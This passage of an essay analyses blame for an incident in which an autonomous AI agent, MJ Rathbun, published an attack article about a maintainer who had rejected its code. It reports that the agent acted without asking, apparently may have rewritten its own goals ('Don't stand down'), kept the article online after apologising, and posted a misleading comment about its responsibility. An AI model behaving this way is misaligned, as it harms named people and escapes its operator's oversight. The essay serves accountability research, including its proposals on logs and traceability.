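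Keshet requires an agent to be able to regard its actions as its own. MJ Rathbun wrote as if it did, and so did another agent, which Wikipedia's editors had banned. According to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, that agent wrote about its articles, "I chose them." But Keshet argues that a model can produce such sentences without taking any stance towards them, so nothing either agent wrote could show that it meets the requirement. This makes the requirement easy to apply to new cases, provided one already accepts Keshet's view of language models.

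List and Pettit's conditions depend more on what happened. The agent had reasonable access to the relevant knowledge, because the discussion on GitHub explained why the task was for beginners. It also had enough control to act differently, for example by looking for another bug. The remaining condition is moral agency. *Beyond Personhood* (2024), which discusses the same conditions, allows that AI systems may be able to represent complex moral judgments. The agent's apology looks like such a judgment, but the agent left the article online, which suggests the judgment had limited influence on its actions.

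### Which person?

None of the five definitions singles out the operator, the developers of OpenClaw, or the companies whose models the operator used as the responsible party. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a way to divide responsibility among parties like these. It centers on the software that coordinates the model and its tools, because this software represents its designer's intentions. Under its proposal, end users who agree to the arrangement become responsible for using it safely, and the provider remains responsible only for serious bugs.

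Under this scheme, the operator would be responsible for most of what happened, which seems right. The operator chose the harness, gave the agent its accounts and told it not to ask before responding. But the scheme relies on an agreement between the provider and the user, and Shambaugh never agreed to anything. The model companies may have some responsibility too. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such an article when people ask through their websites, while this agent did not refuse. But no single company could see everything the agent was doing, because the operator kept switching models.

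The agent's account also posted a comment about who was responsible, which Shambaugh quotes. According to the comment, a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can do little more than add a note to the agent's prompt, and a boss who corrects a subordinate afterwards "bears less responsibility than one who preaches restraint beforehand". Neither point is convincing, because an operator can switch an agent off, as this one eventually did, and a boss who gave a warning in advance is normally *less* to blame. The comment also included the claim that the agent had deployed itself, so Shambaugh is right to give the comment little weight.

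### Changing one fact at a time

Definitions of agency classify systems, but we blame people for particular acts, and not every movement an agent makes is its act. So for each change to the story, we should ask both whether the system still counts as an agent and whether the attack was still its act.

Suppose first that the operator wrote the article and the agent only uploaded it. The system would still meet Bent's requirements, because it also found bugs and submitted code over several days. But the attack would be the operator's act, so the operator would be to blame for a deliberate attack instead of for poor supervision. If there was no agent, a scenario to which Shambaugh gives a 5 per cent probability, there would be no system to classify.

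Now suppose that the agent wrote the article by itself, but the operator read and approved it before publication. The agent would meet the same definitions in the table, since it would have done the same research and writing. It would have less decision authority, because it could only have recommended publication, as Claudius could only recommend buying stock. The operator would be much more responsible, because they would have known what they were letting the agent publish.

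By telling the agent not to ask, the operator gave up the chance to say no. That isn't the same as approving an attack, because they may never have imagined that the agent would write one. But they chose how closely to supervise it, and we can blame them for that choice even if their statement is entirely true.

If the harness had erased the agent's memory at the end of each session, the system would have failed Bent's requirement of state that persists between interactions, so it would not have been an agent by that definition. But the log covers about two hours of work, which could fit into one session, so the system might still have published the same article, and the operator would be no less responsible for it.

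The wipe could also have come between writing and publishing. In the next session, the agent would have read its personality file, found a finished draft and perhaps published it without remembering why Shambaugh had refused the code. It would then be even harder to blame under List and Pettit's knowledge condition, although it could have looked up the discussion. The operator would still have left it free to publish whatever it found.

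If nobody ever identifies the operator, the system is still as much of an agent and the operator is just as responsible, because the attack itself is the same. But nobody can make the operator explain themselves, take the article down or pay compensation. This is close to what happened, since the operator has apologised only under a pseudonym. In such cases people may be tempted to blame the agent instead, because it has a name and a website.

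Agency and responsibility therefore don't always change together. If the operator wrote the attack, that changes both whose act it was and how much the operator is to blame. If the operator approved it, only the operator's responsibility changes. A wiped memory changes only the verdict on agency, and a missing operator changes neither.

It is uncertain who wrote the line "Don't stand down", and the answer might change the agent's degree of agency and the operator's blame in opposite directions. If the operator wrote it, an aggressive response was easier to foresee. If the agent added it after reading Moltbook, the agent had a larger part in forming its own goals, which would make it more of an agent on van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's definition. The operator would then be somewhat less to blame for the line, but still to blame for not checking a file that they knew could change.

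### How people divide the blame

Experiments suggest that people are willing to blame a machine. In 2021 Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha published two experiments, each with 200 participants, about decisions to release defendants on bail. Participants judged AI systems and humans on eight kinds of responsibility. They blamed both to a similar degree for the same decision and expected both to justify it, but they thought humans had more of the kinds of responsibility that concern present and future duties.

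In three studies published in 2023, with 1,153 participants, the same researchers compared how much people blame AI systems, their designers and their users. When participants thought a system's behaviour was unfair or harmful, they blamed the designers and users more, but this had little or no effect on how much they blamed the system. That depended mainly on whether they thought it was appropriate to blame a machine at all. If this also holds for AI agents, how much people blame MJ Rathbun would depend more on their view of machines than on what the agent did.

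In a 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues, participants read about crashes in which a car driven jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. If only one driver had made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. If both had made errors, they blamed the machine less. Both the operator and the agent seem to have made mistakes in this case, so readers might likewise put most of the blame for the attack on the operator.

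But none of these studies involved a system that published its own side of the story. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of commenters sided with the agent. He based this only on the comments he happened to see, but it suggests that it matters which account people read first. Researchers could test this by giving some people the agent's article and others Shambaugh's account, then asking each group how much blame the agent, the operator, OpenClaw's developers and the model companies each deserve.

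### Tracing the attack to a person

Under each of Shambaugh's three explanations, a person was at fault. Whoever ran the account was careless, directed or approved the attack, or wrote the article. Finding that person is therefore more urgent than working out how autonomous the agent was.

Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh suggested a way for them to prove they ran the agent. They would send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. A match would show that the sender controlled the account, but not the sender's name or whether they had been in control on the day of the attack.

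A good log could have answered most of the remaining questions. It would need at least four kinds of entry, each with a time:

- every message from the operator, which would show whether they ordered or approved the attack;
- every version of the personality file and what changed it, which would show who added "Don't stand down";
- every call to a model, with the name of the model, which would show whether an AI wrote the article;
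- every tool call, which would show how the article got onto the blog.

As with Ash, the log would have to be kept where the owner couldn't reach it. MJ Rathbun's operator controlled the agent's machine and deleted it, which may have destroyed the only evidence that could confirm the operator's story.

A log shows what happened, but someone also has to connect the agent to a person. Two months before the attack, participants at a workshop in Washington warned of a coming "traceability crisis", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025). Existing login and record-keeping systems are built on the assumption that an identifiable human is behind each online action. The participants wanted "responsibility anchors", such as credible identity markers and records that stay with an agent across services. Some of these methods exist, but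 few organisations apply them consistently, and the methods are too brittle for fast, hard-to-reverse actions.

The workshop also suggested that investigators may have to rely on probabilities. Shambaugh's odds are an informal example. They helped him judge how the attack came about, but he couldn't use them to identify who was behind it.

Adam Schiavi, a doctor and bioethicist, makes a stricter proposal in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*. Every agent would have a publicly named "human-of-record", who authorises a defined range of actions and remains answerable even if the agent goes beyond it. That person could stop the agent at any time, and each of its actions could be traced back to them. Schiavi wants to prevent "responsibility laundering", in which people escape blame by saying the bot did it. Under this proposal, MJ Rathbun's operator might have been allowed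 to let it submit code and write about its work, but not to let it publish articles about named people without asking.

Making the operator's name public is the most questionable part. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. A platform such as GitHub could instead check who runs each agent and keep the name private unless a court orders its disclosure. The operator would still have to answer for the agent, but wouldn't have to face angry strangers online.

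Neither arrangement would stop someone determined to hide, who could run an openly available model at home and give it an account that looks human. Shambaugh therefore wants platforms to have a duty to enforce rules on identifying agents and tracing their owners. That would help most with careless operators, who have less reason than a deliberate harasser to forge an identity. He also asked GitHub to keep MJ Rathbun's account, to preserve the agent's side of the public record now that its machine is gone.
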